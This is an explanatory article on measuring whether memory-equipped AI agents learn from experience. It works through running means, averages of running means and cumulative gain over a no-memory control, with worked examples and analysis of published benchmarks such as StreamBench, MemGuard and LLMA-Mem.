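# Measuring whether AI agents learn from experience: running means, averages of running means and cumulative gain over a no-memory control

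## Task streams, memory and what counts as learning

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as querying a database or editing a file. Many agents now save something from each task in a memory and consult it on later tasks. Such an agent should improve with practice, and since 2024 researchers have built tests to find out whether it does. They give the agent a long series of related tasks, score it on each, and summarize the scores in a few numbers, including the running mean, the average of the running means, and the cumulative gain over the same agent with its memory switched off.

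To show that an agent has learned, an evaluation needs evidence that experience changed the agent's ability. A high score is evidence only of the ability itself. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks and still be no better at them than when it started.

### How an agent can improve while its weights stay fixed

A language model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. They can also be changed after deployment, but Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) note in *StreamBench* that frequent updates have become expensive as models have grown, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that updates can damage abilities the model already had and are hard to undo. So most agents run on fixed weights, and the model itself is the same on the thousandth task as on the first. The prompt, which is the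 text the model reads before it acts, can still change.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) breaks the cycle into steps. Before a task, the agent searches its memory for relevant entries. It adds these to the prompt alongside the task, and the model produces an answer. The agent then writes a new memory entry from the task, its answer and any feedback on whether the answer was right. The next task starts with the same model and a slightly different memory.

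A test from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, makes this concrete. The agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it manages not to use. The designers made the database awkward on purpose. A column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent without memory has to rediscover the business about cents every time it matters. An agent that wrote it down after the third question can read its note on the fourth and save the queries. (Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of the notes become wrong.)

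Memory here means anything the agent keeps from earlier tasks that can affect later ones: full transcripts, short notes, general rules drawn from several tasks or, in some systems, updated weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version in which the memory is a set of files that agents read and write with ordinary commands. Anthropic later added "dreaming", which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that goes through past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory between runs.

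None of this guarantees improvement. The agent has to choose what to write down before it knows which tasks are coming, a difficulty that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats as central to the design problem. Retrieval can also fail. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before it saw each task. The right rule reached the prompt on only 40 of the 154 occasions when memory contained it. An entry that reaches the prompt can still be useless. Wei and colleagues contrast remembering the solutions of one quadratic equation with remembering to use the quadratic formula, and only the formula helps with the next equation. Evidence of learning therefore has to come from what the agent does on later tasks, not from the size or accuracy of its memory.

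### Streams, runs, scores and gains

A task stream is a series of tasks, numbered 1 to T, that the agent attempts in a fixed order. Wu and colleagues introduced streams with feedback to the testing of language agents in StreamBench. They took existing datasets, shuffled each one into a fixed random order, and told the agent after each answer only whether it was right. In one of their streams, the agent has to match each of 1,764 patient profiles to one of 49 diagnoses.

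A year later, *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,396 tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts), designed so that the same skills recur. It requires the tasks to run strictly in sequence. Earlier agent benchmarks such as WebArena and AgentBench ran many tasks in parallel to save time, which makes it unclear which tasks count as earlier experience for others.

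In a stateful run, the agent carries its memory from task to task. The no-memory control is the same agent on the same tasks, with its memory cleared before each one; papers also call it the stateless or reset run. The score S_t is the result on task t at the time the agent attempts it. Nobody goes back later to see whether the agent could now do better. The gain g_t is the difference between the two runs on the same task:

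g_t = S_t (stateful run) − S_t (no-memory control)

If the agent scores 70 on a task with its memory and 50 without, the gain is 20. A negative gain means the agent did worse with its memory. Asawa and colleagues, who use this definition, subtract task by task because whatever makes a task easy or hard for a given agent affects both scores equally and so cancels out.

### Why a benchmark average cannot show learning

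Most benchmarks give a model a set of separate tasks, reset it before each one, and report its average score. Because of the resets, the model cannot carry anything it learns on one task into the next.

Asawa and colleagues argue that switching memory on and running the same batch in sequence doesn't fix the method. Benchmark designers usually choose diverse, independent tasks, so little from one task is useful in the next, and a sufficiently capable model does well without carrying anything over. For a stream to test learning, they say, the agent must start well below the maximum score, the tasks must share some structure that the agent can't already know from training, and the early tasks must give it enough feedback to work that structure out.

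Even on a well-made stream, the average discards the order of the scores. An agent that scores 40, 50 and 60 has the same average as one that scores 60, 50 and 40.

Plotting an agent's scores in task order shows whether they rise. A rise is decent evidence of learning if all the tasks are equally hard, but they seldom are. If the easier tasks happen to fall near the end of the stream, scores will rise even for an agent with no memory. Luck can also produce a rise, because a language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a short stream, a few lucky passes near the end are enough to make the scores rise.

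A memory can also help an agent in ways that have nothing to do with accumulating experience. An agent with a memory usually reads more text before it acts, and often does more computation, and either of these can help by itself. The diagnosis stream in Wu and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. Adding the same few worked examples to every prompt raised their models' average from 52.9% correct with a bare instruction to 61.0%. Two of the memory methods they tried, both of which stored the agent's wrong answers along with its right ones, did worse than the fixed examples, at 54.0% and 55.1%. A method that stored only the answers marked correct reached 70.6%, and its lead over the fixed examples makes a plausible case for learning. On a plotted curve, a steady advantage from extra text or computation can look like a jump once the memory has something in it, followed by a level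 stretch.

### Three different claims

The claim that an agent "learns from experience" might mean that the agent is good at the tasks, that its memory helps, or that its memory helps more as experience grows. Scores alone can show that the agent is good at the tasks. To show that memory helps, one also needs a no-memory control. To show that it helps more with experience, one must use that control and check when in the stream the gains occur.

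These claims come apart in practice. On the database tasks in Zheng and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct succeeded 82% of the time with nothing from the past in its prompt, and between 71% and 77% of the time when the prompt included its recent successes. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 19% with no past successes to 78% with 64 of them. Anyone choosing by score alone would pick the Qwen model, without its memory. But it was the Llama model that memory helped, and enormously. (Both models are old by now, and nothing here depends on their being typical.)

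Published results often support only the claim that memory helps. *ArcMemo* (2025), for example, reports that a memory of general concepts raised scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, by 7.5% relative to a strong baseline without memory. A single figure like this doesn't show whether the benefit grew, stayed level or shrank over time.

Companies' own figures are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that the Japanese firm Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% using agents with memory, but it describes no comparison with the same agents doing the same work with memory off. The improvement may well be real and due to memory, but without that control we can't tell how much of it came from memory rather than from something else that changed.

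The claim that memory helps more as experience grows comes closest to what people usually mean by learning on the job. But memory can help at first and later do harm, which a test that stops early would miss. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment with Mem0, a system that automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones. The experimenters gave it a growing number of training dialogues and tested it on the same 50 questions at intervals, against a reset version. The agent with memory was about 3 points ahead after 64 dialogues, 10 points behind after 128, and nearly 12 behind after 256, on figures pooled over two sets of three task orders. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in memories that a language model repeatedly condenses, which become more useful for a while and then perform worse than the no-memory baseline.

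### Ten tasks and three agents

An invented example lets us compare the measures on scores we already know. Three agents, A, B and C, each attempt the same stream of ten tasks, scored out of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three have identical scores with memory off, so they share one control column. The number in brackets is the gain.

| Task | No-memory control | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
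|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 (0) | 70 (30) | 53 (13) |
| 2 | 60 | 60 (0) | 90 (30) | 73 (13) |
| 3 | 50 | 50 (0) | 70 (20) | 63 (13) |
| 4 | 30 | 40 (10) | 50 (20) | 43 (13) |
| 5 | 50 | 60 (10) | 60 (10) | 63 (13) |
| 6 | 60 | 70 (10) | 70 (10) | 73 (13) |
| 7 | 40 | 60 (20) | 50 (10) | 53 (13) |
| 8 | 50 | 70 (20) | 50 (0) | 63 (13) |
| 9 | 30 | 60 (30) | 30 (0) | 43 (13) |
| 10 | 50 | 80 (30) | 50 (0) | 63 (13) |
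| Average score | 46 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

All three agents average 59, against 46 for the control, so memory gives each the same average gain of 13 points. But the gain grows with experience only for agent A. Agent B has agent A's gains in reverse order, falling to zero by task 8. Agent C gains 13 points on every task.

Agent A's scores also show how much improvement varying difficulty can hide. A scores exactly 60 on tasks 2, 5, 7 and 9, while the control scores 60, 50, 40 and 30. The tasks were getting harder, and A's gain over the control rose from 0 to 10, 20 and then 30.

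If an agent's memory starts out empty, it can't help on task 1, so an agent that learns only from the stream should begin with a gain of about zero, as A does. Agent C's 13 points on task 1 must then come from something else, perhaps extra instructions or computation that come with the memory software. The same is true of agent B's 30 points, unless B started with notes from earlier work that suited the first few tasks and then went out of date. If C had gained nothing on task 1 and a steady amount from task 2 onwards, the cause would be harder to identify, because C might have learned everything useful from a single task or might simply do better when given any worked example.

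## The running mean of scores

A common way to show an agent's progress through a task stream is to plot its average score so far. After task t, this running mean is

AS(t) = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_t) / t

Many papers call the running mean cumulative accuracy or cumulative success rate. It requires only the scores, and it turns a jagged series of passes and failures into a readable curve. But each point averages all the agent's scores since task 1 and is easy to misread as the agent's current ability.

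### How each new score moves the curve

The first t − 1 scores add up to (t − 1) × AS(t − 1). Adding the new score, dividing by t and rearranging gives

AS(t) = AS(t − 1) + (S_t − AS(t − 1)) / t

So each new score moves the average towards itself, by one t-th of the distance between them.

The curve therefore rises whenever the new score is above the average of the earlier scores, whether or not the agent is improving. Suppose an agent has averaged 50 over ten tasks and then scores 90, 75 and 60. Its scores are falling, but its running mean rises each time, to 53.6, 55.4 and 55.8.

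The running mean also moves in smaller steps as the stream goes on. A score 40 points above the past average raises it by 20 points on task 2, by 4 on task 10 and by 0.4 on task 100. On pass-or-fail tasks, scored 0 or 100, the large early steps make the left end of the curve nearly useless. If an agent passes each task with a probability of one half, its running mean after t tasks will typically be about 50/√t points off its true level, which is 25 points after four tasks and 5 after a hundred. Because the steps shrink for every agent, a flat right-hand end doesn't show that learning has stopped.

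The curve also lags behind any change in ability. Suppose the agent's true level is p for the first s tasks and q from then on. Ignoring luck, its scores up to task t add up to sp + (t − s)q, and dividing by t gives

AS(t) = q − (q − p)s / t

If an agent's score jumps from 40 to 80 after task 50 and stays there, its running mean is only 60 at task 100 and 70 at task 200. The remaining error halves each time the number of tasks doubles, so the running mean doesn't reach 79 until task 2,000. If the agent instead improves by the same amount on every task, its running mean climbs at half the true rate. Declines appear just as slowly, so an agent that drops from 80 to 40 after task 50 still has a running mean of 60 at task 100.

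### The curves of the three agents

These are the running means for the ten-task example, rounded to one decimal place.

| After task | No-memory control | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| 5 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
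| 6 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 61.3 |
| 7 | 47.1 | 54.3 | 65.7 | 60.1 |
| 8 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 60.5 |
| 9 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| 10 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

All three curves end at 59, the average of the ten scores, so reporting only the last point is the same as reporting a benchmark average. The order of the scores affects only the path to 59, which rises from 40 for A and falls from a peak of 80 for B.

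B's curve stays above A's until the last task, even though A outscored B on each of the last four tasks, by 10, 20, 30 and 30 points. B's gain over the control was zero from task 8 onwards, but its running mean still finishes 13 points above the control's, only because of its gains on the earlier tasks.

The control's curve also moves, but only because the tasks vary in difficulty. It rises from 40 to 50, falls to 45, rises to 48 and ends at 46. Agent C's curve rises from 53 to 59, which could be mistaken for learning, but the control's curve rises by the same 6 points because task 1 was harder than average. Agent A's curve rises by only 0.4 on task 9, even though memory raised its score on that hard task by 30 points.

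### Origins in data-stream research

The running mean is older than language-model agents. Researchers who study data streams work with models that classify items as they arrive, with no natural point at which to stop and test the model. They instead test the model on each item before training it on that item. The model predicts the item's label, the evaluator scores the prediction, and the model then learns from the true label. This way, the evaluator doesn't need to set aside any items for testing.

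The field calls this "prequential" evaluation, short for "predictive sequential". *Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation* (2019) gives the premise that statistical inference is meant to forecast future observations one at a time, not to report how accurate past forecasts were. The simplest prequential measure, however, is an average of all past scores.

Researchers in this field also knew about the lag. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, prove that on an endless stream whose statistics never change, the running error rate converges to the lowest error any classifier could reach, provided the learning algorithm eventually reaches that error. On a stream that ends, the running error rate overstates the current error of a model that has improved, because it still includes the model's early mistakes. Gama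 and colleagues therefore defend versions of prequential error that gradually discount old results.

Around 2021, researchers in online continual learning, who train neural networks on streams of images, adopted the plain running mean as "average online accuracy". One of their standard streams, CLOC, has 39 million Flickr photographs in chronological order, and the model must predict where each was taken. StreamBench and its successors apply the same test-then-learn order to agents, usually updating the agent's memory instead of training it. Their streams are far shorter, so early noise that would barely affect the mean over millions of photographs can dominate it over sixty tasks.

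### A high running mean from repeated answers

A classifier can score well on an image stream without learning much. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built a "blind" classifier that predicts the most common of the last few labels without using the images. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 possible labels, repeating the previous label gave an online accuracy of 50%, against 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels gave 17%.

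This works because similar pictures appear close together, presumably because people upload several photographs of the same place at once. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern of bursts and warns that online accuracy can hide important characteristics of the data.

Real neural networks can do the same. Hammoud and colleagues deliberately built one, OverAdapt, that adjusts only its last layer and trains only on the newest images. It reached 82% online accuracy on the landmark stream, more than 30 points above the best existing method they tried. The final model scored 5% on a retention test, which used images like those from the whole stream. A network trained on images drawn evenly from the whole past had an online accuracy of 34% but scored 42% on the retention test.

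To fix this, they tested the model on images slightly further ahead. They chose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier did no better than chance, which was 256 images on the landmark stream and 16,384 on CLOC. With that gap, the networks trained only on the newest images lost about 70 points on the landmark stream. Those trained on all past images scored about the same as before, which now put them ahead.

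Near-duplicate tasks cause the equivalent problem for agents. If a support agent receives the same ticket five times in slightly different words, it can fail once, see the right answer, and copy it four times, which raises its running mean. Its owner may want this behavior if real tickets repeat in the same way, but the higher mean is weak evidence that the agent would handle a new kind of ticket any better.

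Wei and colleagues found that ReMem, their agent that edits its own memory while it works, gained most from memory on datasets whose tasks resembled each other. The correlation between similarity and gain was 0.72 with one model and 0.56 with another. Similar tasks make it easier both to apply a general lesson and to copy an old answer, so we can't tell from these correlations which the agent was doing.

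The gap that Hammoud and colleagues used wouldn't help much here. Their networks exploited the last few labels, but an agent with a searchable memory can find a duplicate from hundreds of tasks ago. Shuffling the stream breaks up bursts but also leaves the duplicates in. A better check might be an agent version of the blind classifier, a program that finds the most similar earlier task and repeats its answer. If that program scores nearly as well as the agent, the stream mostly tests lookup.

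### Published curves for agents

Wei and colleagues plot running means for ReMem and a simpler baseline called History. They caption the plots for the four interactive datasets as rolling averages and "not learning curves", and add in the text that individual trajectories aren't meaningful in isolation. But they refer to "learning trends" in the caption to the next set of plots, which covers question-answering and tool-use datasets. Both sets are better read as rolling averages than as learning curves.

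The interactive streams are short, ranging from 60 planning problems to 134 household tasks. With 60 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate near one half, the typical chance error is still more than 6 percentage points at the end of the curve. Wei and colleagues also infer "more stable retention" from these plots, but a running mean can't show retention directly, since the agent never returns to the early tasks.

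In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the running mean after each fifth of the stream. MemGuard is a memory system in which a language model grades each finished attempt, and the grades influence which memories the agent keeps and retrieves. On the four main benchmarks, the methods start close together. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small memories and to averages that are still sensitive to task difficulty. They also plot the average number of steps per task. The no-memory agent's curve also drifts in that plot, which they attribute mainly to natural variation in difficulty.

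Their longest test is more informative because they report it in two ways. They gave an agent all 2,294 issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests, in the order people filed them. They ran the agent twice with MemGuard and twice with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that extracts reasoning strategies from successes and failures. The table gives MemGuard's lead in percentage points of issues resolved.

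| Part of stream | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in running mean at the end of that fifth | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| Lead within that fifth alone | 0.00 | 0.66 | 4.04 | 4.25 | 5.88 |

By the last fifth, MemGuard was resolving almost 6 points more issues than ReasoningBank, about twice the lead in the running mean. The growth in the lead is interesting, but this test had no no-memory agent. MemGuard may have been getting better, or ReasoningBank may have been getting worse as its memory filled up. (Both systems had the same limit on active memories, and Wang and colleagues suggest that careful management matters more as memory approaches its capacity of 384 records.)

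When a paper gives only running means, a reader can often recover the later scores anyway. The average over tasks a + 1 to b is

(b × AS(b) − a × AS(a)) / (b − a)

This is useful for the results in *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its own history and can look up the original details. The tests used two StreamBench streams: the diagnosis tasks and a set in which the agent picks one of 50 software tools. Unlike in the original StreamBench, the agents saw the correct answer after each attempt. The top three methods after 150 tasks continued to task 300. Letta and A-Mem, two other memory systems, were in the top three on both streams. The last column below is calculated from the other two, with each figure adjusted to a whole number of tasks.

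| Stream and method | AS(150) | AS(300) | Average on tasks 151–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Hippocam | 87.3 | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| Diagnosis, Letta | 86.0 | 91.7 | 97.3 |
| Diagnosis, A-Mem | 84.0 | 91.3 | 98.7 |
| Tools, Hippocam | 76.0 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Tools, Letta | 76.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Tools, A-Mem | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

On diagnosis, Hippocam and A-Mem each got 148 of 150 patients right in the second half. Hippocam still leads by 1.7 points in the running mean because it got five more answers right in the first half, so Zeng and colleagues' statement that it maintains its lead is true only of the running mean. On the tool tasks, the running mean instead understates Hippocam's improvement, showing only half of the gain of just over 5 points.

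It's unclear how much of this is learning, because Zeng and colleagues ran the same model without a memory system only on the first 150 tasks, where it scored 74.7 on diagnosis and 63.3 on tools. The increase of 11 to 15 points on diagnosis in all three agents seems too large to be explained by easier patients alone, at least if the patients came in random order. The increases on the tool tasks are small enough that differences in difficulty or luck could easily explain them, especially as these are single runs.

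### Windows, fading and blocks

The simplest way to reduce the lag is to use a sliding window, which averages only the last w scores. For the agent that jumps from 40 to 80 after task 50, a window of 20 gives 60 at task 60 and 80 from task 70 on. The running mean at task 70 is still 51.

Exponential fading gives every past score a little less weight each time a new one arrives. ADLStream's *PrequentialEvaluator*, a component of a software library for learning from streams, does this with two totals. In terms of scores, the update is

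total = new score + α × old total

count = 1 + α × old count

and the faded average is the total divided by the count. The fading factor α lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives back the running mean, and setting it to 0 leaves only the latest score. With α = 0.9, the average is eventually about as noisy as a window of 19 scores. After the same jump it gives 66 at task 60, 75 at task 70 and just under 80 at task 100, so it reacts sooner than the window of 20 and takes longer to finish.

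In experiments on changing data streams, Gama and colleagues found that detecting a change quickly required forgetting old scores, either with a sliding window or by fading. They favoured fading because it is faster to compute and doesn't require storing past scores. Storage hardly matters for an agent that attempts a few hundred tasks, and a window is easier to explain.

Block means, like those in the second row of the MemGuard table, are separate averages of consecutive stretches of the stream. Neighbouring points on a sliding-window curve share all but one of their scores, so a few lucky passes can produce a smooth and convincing hump. Block means avoid this overlap but show less detail, because a change partway through a block appears as an intermediate value.

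Each method requires evaluators to choose a window length, a fading factor, or block boundaries. Giving older scores less weight reduces the lag but increases the noise. On pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate near one half, the typical error is 11 percentage points with a window of 20 tasks and 5 with a window of 100. On a stream of 60 tasks, there may be no good setting. Evaluators should at least fix their choice before they see the results, and they should publish the individual scores so that others can try a different one.

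In the ten-task example, with two blocks of five, A's mean score rises from 50 to 68, B's falls from 68 to 50, and C's stays at 59. These means show all three trends correctly, but only because the control happens to average 46 in both halves. With blocks of two, the control's means are 50, 40, 55, 45 and 40, and C's are 63, 53, 68, 58 and 53. C seems to get steadily worse from the third block on, although its memory adds 13 points on every task.

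## The average of running means

A paper that tests several agents on several task streams would need a page of curves to show all their running means. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, instead give one number per run, the average of all the points on the curve. For a stream of T tasks it is

AAS = (AS(1) + AS(2) + … + AS(T)) / T

AAS mostly reflects how the agent did near the start, although it is presented as a summary of performance over a system's entire lifetime. It does include every score, but the first score is part of all T running means and the last is part of only one.

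### The weight of each task

The score on task i enters every running mean from AS(i) onwards, and AS(t) gives it a weight of 1/t. Adding up these weights and dividing by T gives the task's total weight in AAS:

w_i = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/T) / T

If H_n stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H_0 = 0, this is the same as

w_i = (H_T − H_(i−1)) / T

The weights add up to 1, so AAS is a weighted average of the scores. The first k tasks together make up (k/T) × (1 + H_T − H_k) of the total weight. On a stream of 100 tasks, the shares are as follows.

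| Part of stream | Share of AAS | Share of plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5.2% | 1% |
| Tasks 1–10 | 33% | 10% |
| Tasks 1–50 | 84% | 50% |
| Tasks 91–100 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Task 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

Tasks 1 to 37 count for more than they would in a plain average, and tasks 38 to 100 count for less. On longer streams, too, about the first 37% of tasks get extra weight.

Decision analysts call the same numbers rank order centroid weights, which *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) defines by the same formula. They are meant for people who can rank criteria by importance but can't say how much each one matters. Choosing AAS therefore amounts to ranking the tasks by importance in the order they arrived.

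Uneven weights also make a measure noisier. Suppose that luck affects each score independently, with variance σ². The plain average then has a variance of σ²/T. For AAS, we need the covariance between each pair of running means AS(s) and AS(t), which is σ² divided by the larger of s and t. There are 2m − 1 ordered pairs in which the larger number is m, and summing (2m − 1)/m from m = 1 to T gives 2T − H_T. So

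variance of AAS = σ² × (2T − H_T) / T²

The variance of the AAS is (2T − H_T)/T times that of the plain average, or 1.95 times for 100 tasks. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate near one half, this raises the typical chance error from 5 percentage points to 7. The AAS of 100 tasks is about as noisy as the plain average of 51 tasks.

### AAS for the three agents

In the ten-task example, task 1 alone carries 29% of the weight and task 10 carries 1%.

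| | No-memory control | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 46 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| AAS | 46.6 | 51.7 | 68.1 | 59.6 |

The fading agent, B, scores the highest of the three by a wide margin, and the improving agent, A, scores the lowest. Each agent leads the control by 13 points in the plain average, but in the average of running means the leads are about 5 points for A, 13 for C and 22 for B.

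A longer stream would eventually correct this. If each agent kept its latest gain, 30 points for A and zero for B, A's plain average would overtake B's on task 11, but its AAS wouldn't overtake B's until task 24.

The same thing happens when scores change gradually. An agent whose score climbs evenly from 40 to 80 has a plain average of 60 and an AAS of 50, so AAS reflects only a quarter of its 40-point improvement. An agent that declines evenly from 80 to 40 also averages 60, but its AAS is 70.

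Agents like B occur in practice. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) compares memory methods for language models and finds that methods with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how their accuracy changes over a stream. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, several methods did well early and then got worse. AAS would tend to rank such a method above one that improved over the stream and had the same average accuracy.

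AAS is more useful alongside the plain average than alone. If memory raises AAS by less than it raises the plain average, its gains tended to come late in the stream, as A's did. If it raises AAS by more, they tended to come early. The test is crude because a few early tasks can determine the result, but readers can apply it to any paper that reports both numbers for both runs.

### The re-tested measure behind it

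AAS looks almost identical to an older measure from continual learning, where the main worry is that training on new material destroys what a network knew before. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, define "anytime accuracy" as the model's average accuracy on test sets for everything it has met so far. If a(k, i) is the accuracy on test set i of the model as it stands after step k, then

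AA_k = (a(k, 1) + a(k, 2) + … + a(k, k)) / k

and averaged anytime accuracy, or AAA, is the average of AA_1 to AA_T. Each new point requires a new test on all the earlier material. AAS instead reuses the one score, S_i, from the agent's first attempt at task i.

An agent might score 80 on each of three tasks when it first attempts them, but its score on each one might drop soon afterwards. Re-testing it after every task might give these results.

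| After task | Re-test on task 1 | Re-test on task 2 | Re-test on task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | | | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 46.7 |

Its AAA is 62.2, but its AAS is 80 because all three first-attempt scores are 80. AAS reflects forgetting only if a later task needs what the agent has forgotten.

In real systems, a method can have higher one-time scores than another and still forget more. *From Generic to Dedicated* (Wu, Wang and Lin, 2026) compares two ways of averaging a network's weights during training on a stream of images. One gave higher accuracy on each task immediately after the network learned it, but also more forgetting.

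The weights also mean something different in the two measures. Each AA_k is a new measurement of the current model, so AAA counts every point in the model's learning equally, while AAS counts the early points most.

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues wanted to expose methods that are useless until the stream ends. One such method, GDumb, stores a sample of images from the stream and trains on them only at the end. On a stream made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, GDumb with the largest memory had the highest final accuracy of the continual-learning methods, 61.3%, but an AAA of 0.

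Less extreme methods can also rank differently on final accuracy and AAA. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) tested nine methods on a stream of images from 100 classes. MIR finished with 29.4% accuracy and SCR with 28.3%, but MIR's AAA was 33.1 and SCR's was 42.1. Because the study kept re-testing the models, the 9-point difference means that SCR was more accurate for much of the stream. A similar difference in AAS could come from a few early tasks.

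*Continuum* (2021), a paper about software for continual learning, credits an earlier version of AAA, the average of the accuracies after each task, to Rebuffi and colleagues. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues credit AAA itself to *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020), as does *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (2024). But OSAKA scores each batch of data as it arrives and never retests earlier batches, which makes its score closer to a running mean. The paper defends this choice by arguing that it is unrealistic to demand good performance on every old task when computing power is limited, and that partly forgetting a rare task can free capacity for common ones. Old tasks return in OSAKA's streams, so a model that has forgotten them still loses accuracy when they do.

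For AAS, Wu, Luo and colleagues cite two other papers instead. *On Anytime Learning at Macroscale* (Caccia, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds up a model's error on one fixed test set after each large batch of data. The "average incremental performance" in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025), a survey, re-tests the agent on earlier tasks. Unlike AAS, both measures involve fresh tests.

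There are good reasons not to re-test agents. Re-testing an agent on every task so far, after each of 100 tasks, would take 5,050 attempts instead of 100, and each attempt may involve dozens of calls to a language model. Agents' tasks are also often one-offs, without the separate test images that image researchers have for each class, and an agent that attempts a task again may simply look up its old answer. But a result calculated without re-tests shouldn't be interpreted the same way as AAA.

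Even with re-tests, an average doesn't show whether an agent is improving, because a steady agent and an improving one can have the same average. This applies to average incremental performance, which *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) says captures "the learning trend". *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares averaging a learning curve over time to fitting a horizontal line through it, and recommends publishing the curves too.

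### When early scores should count for more

AAS is exactly the right measure if a user is equally likely to stop after any of the T tasks and cares about the average score up to that point, because AAS is the expected value of that average. If the user cares instead about the total score up to that point, early tasks still count for more, because the user is more likely to reach them. But the first half of a 100-task stream then carries 75% of the weight instead of 84%.

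Early failures can also be especially costly. A support agent that mishandles a new customer's first three requests may never get a fourth.

Some competitions deliberately favour early performance. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) describes a competition for programs that train machine-learning models without human help. Each program had 20 minutes per task, and its score was the area under its performance curve, with time on a logarithmic scale to emphasise the beginning. *AutoSpeech 2020* (2020), which describes a similar contest for speech recordings, states that this scale weights performance at time t in proportion to 1/(t + t_0), where t_0 is a constant.

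Unstated weights in a score can mislead even the people being scored. *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes* (2011) was written by entrants in a contest for programs that choose which examples to have labelled. They had cautiously started with small requests. When they worked out the weights in the contest's log-scaled score, they were surprised to find that their first measurement counted for more than their last on every dataset but one.

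For most tests of learning, though, the late tasks matter more, because the agent has more experience to draw on by then. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how quickly an agent improves at the start could count the tasks it needs to reach an acceptable score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* discusses this option. It works better with a block mean than with single scores, because one lucky early pass can meet the threshold too soon.

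### The LLMA-Mem experiments

Wu, Luo and colleagues used AAS to evaluate LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams of agents. It keeps a record of each task, with one to three lessons that a language model extracts from it. After every five tasks, it groups similar lessons and turns those behind repeated successes into general procedures. It also tracks which agents are good at what. Before acting, an agent looks for a relevant procedure and uses individual records if it finds none.

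The tasks came from MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for teams of language-model agents. There were 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. Wu, Luo and colleagues ran them with four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-next-80B and Qwen3-32B-Instruct). They compared LLMA-Mem with a no-memory control, the benchmark's own memory system (MARBLE) and A-Mem, which keeps a network of linked notes.

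Each task has two scores. The task score rates the result, and the communication score rates how well the agents planned and talked to each other. S_t is the average of the two, so communication counts as much as the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including for teams that ran on the same model.

LLMA-Mem had a higher AAS than the control in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and domain, and the highest of all four systems in 8. Its largest leads over the control were 5.92 points, for DeepSeek on research, and 3.19, for Qwen3-32B on databases. Wu, Luo and colleagues also report the cumulative gain, which is the sum of the gains over the control. With DeepSeek it ended at 167.0 on coding and 321.8 on research. (They put LLMA-Mem's saving in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, at between 19.4% and 171.7% compared with the other memory systems. Since nobody can save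 more than 100%, these figures presumably express the other systems' extra usage as a share of LLMA-Mem's.)

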